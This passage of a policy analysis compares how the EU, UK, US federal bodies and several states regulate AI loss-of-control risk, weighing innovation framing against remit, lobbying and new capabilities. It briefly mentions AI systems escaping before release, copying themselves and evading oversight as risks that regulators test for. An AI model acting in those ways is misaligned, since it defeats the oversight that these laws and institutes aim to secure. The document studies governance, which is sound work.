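Illinois requires developers' safety frameworks to cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*. Whether the AI Act covers internal use is disputed. A system could escape before it is released, so a law that applied only to released models would come too late.

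Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, much less than the EU can. The EU's maximum is 3% of yearly sales, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion, or 500 times the larger Illinois fine. A developer of that size might obey the Illinois law mostly to protect its reputation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. On this view, a lack of data is a reason to legislate, as it is with the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour. The five-step argument for the framing view assumes the opposite. Ziosi and colleagues still expect California to need better evaluation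 and fuller reports on serious incidents.

### The change in Washington

The US AI Safety Institute dates from November 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (quoted in Kraus). The centre focuses mainly on cyberattacks and weapons, including biological ones. It tests models by agreement with companies and has no power to stop a release.

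This is probably the best case for the framing view, since the government adopted the language of innovation and its testing body now gives little priority to loss of control. But AI-assisted biological attacks are not a present, countable harm either. The administration also wanted to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guidance on AI risk, and some of those are present concerns. Kraus attributes part of the change to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing social policy. That belief would explain this pattern better than a preference for things officials can measure.

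The US government's position shifted again in 2026. The White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, President Trump's order on innovation and security called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

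That same month, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts both events and argues that they amount to licensing in practice. The department could take a product off the market, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation could only ask for cooperation.

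Fear of hacking seems a more likely motive for these actions than fear of losing control, given what Bullock says about Mythos. Outsiders cannot easily check this. In November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials might be testing whether models evade oversight, or only whether they help people attack computer networks.

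Congress could create a clearer power through the proposed FRONTIER Act, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The act would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws already let companies meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. A federal law therefore would not have to create duplicate paperwork for companies.

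The official treatment of loss of control varies widely between these bodies.

| Body | Stages reached | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Named, measured by developers, acted on | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of sales |
| UK AI Security Institute | Named, measured by the institute | No |
| California | Named, assessed by developers, acted on | Yes |
| New York and Illinois | Named, with duties from 2027 | Yes, once the laws are in force |
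| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not among its main subjects | No |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Unclear, because the motive was probably hacking | Yes |

None of these bodies needed to put a monetary value on the risk before acting on it or testing for it. The institute with perhaps the deepest technical knowledge has no legal powers. The states that do have them rely heavily on company disclosures.

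### What each cause would predict

If the framing were the main reason governments neglect loss of control, they should pay less attention to it when they talk more about innovation, but as much attention as before to countable harms. The other explanations predict different patterns.

| Possible cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Missing data | Governments name or regulate the risk only after incidents provide cases to count |
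| Remit | Bodies under the same government differ according to the job they have |
| New capabilities or incidents | Governments act soon after a new model or accident, whatever language they use |
| Lobbying | Duties become weaker where companies have most to lose, whichever risk they address |

Talk of economic opportunity grew in Britain between 2023 and 2025, and the AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias, a present harm that it had promised in 2023 to study. It continued to test for dangers from advanced AI. This is the reverse of what the framing view predicts.

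Statements by the G7 group of large democracies give that view more support. Their 2023 code of conduct for AI developers included testing for models that copy themselves. The leaders' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety". Kraus notes that it also left out deepfake fraud and biological threats, so the leaders' enthusiasm for growth seems to have led them to drop risks of every kind, not only loss of control.

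France changed its position even faster. In 2022 it proposed that the AI Act cover general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and argued for self-regulation. By then Mistral, a French AI company, had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a former minister and one of Mistral's founders, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Fear of losing innovation clearly affected France's position, but so did a well-connected company, and their effects are hard to separate. France was objecting to duties that covered many risks, so its reversal does not show that it considered loss of control less important than fraud.

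California had the same governor in 2024 and 2025, and both decisions involved concern for innovation, but the bill had changed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. This fits the lobbying explanation well. It also fits a modest version of the framing view, in which politicians who worry about innovation accept reporting requirements for loss of control but reject more expensive ways of preventing it.

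The department that wrote Britain's 2023 impact assessment also houses the AI Security Institute. The assessment mentions existential risk in a few paragraphs but leaves it out of its calculations. The institute, established later that year, tests for it. Ministers described AI policy as pro-innovation throughout, but the assessment had to compare the costs and benefits of regulation, while the institute had to find out what advanced systems could do. The remit explanation predicts this difference, although AI also changed rapidly in the few months between the two, which may account for some of it.

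Two bodies within the US Commerce Department differ in a similar way. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed asking companies whether their models could copy themselves, because it had powers to collect information for national defence. The department's testing centre, which has a different remit, now gives loss of control little attention. This comparison is weaker than the British one because the president changed after the 2024 proposal.

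**Changes after new capabilities or incidents.** Within about a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Britain had created its institute, the G7 had agreed its code, and EU negotiators were arguing over rules for general-purpose models. The White House changed course within months of the Mythos announcement. Governments with quite different attitudes to regulation moved at similar times, so new capabilities probably influence when officials take notice. They don't fully determine how much attention officials give, because models kept improving in 2025 while the G7 lost interest in safety.

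Officials do not seem to have waited for incidents before addressing loss of control. California, New York and the EU had all named the risk before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and the Illinois legislature had passed its bill on 29 May. The incidents seem to have mattered more for enforcement, since the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information a few months afterwards. But the Commission's powers had only begun in August, so it might have sent similar questions anyway.

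In these cases, officials' remit is the best explanation of which risks they measure, and new capabilities are the best explanation of when they start. Lobbying and concern about innovation are more plausible as explanations of why the resulting duties are weak or missing. The framing therefore has a real but smaller role than its critics propose, mostly at the last of the four stages.

### Why these cases cannot isolate the framing

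All the governments in this comparison have used the language of innovation to some degree. Researchers therefore cannot observe what officials with comparable AI expertise would have measured without that language.

There are also only about half a dozen governments to compare, while five causes that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Several causes usually changed together. Between Newsom's veto and signature, for example, the bill became weaker, an expert report appeared, companies lobbied and AI improved.

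The cases are also not independent. New York copied much of California's law, and Illinois used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, so the three states provide little more evidence about causes than one would. Experts also move between projects. Marta Ziosi helped lead the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter and later helped write the Carnegie report on California's law. Similar rules in Brussels and Sacramento may partly reflect a small group of like-minded specialists. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments still disagree on important definitions and on whom the rules should cover, but the broad approach has spread.

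The governments examined here are also mostly ones that chose to act on advanced AI. A country that never created a testing institute because its ministers feared slowing innovation would have left few documents to examine. Leaving such countries out makes the framing look less harmful than it may be.

Finally, the safety-versus-innovation framing may have shaped the centres' remits. The administration that told the American centre to resist foreign regulation feared that rules would hold back AI. But its officials may have left out loss of control because they doubted the risk or cared more about hacking. Only records of how they chose the centre's tasks could show whether the framing influenced that choice.
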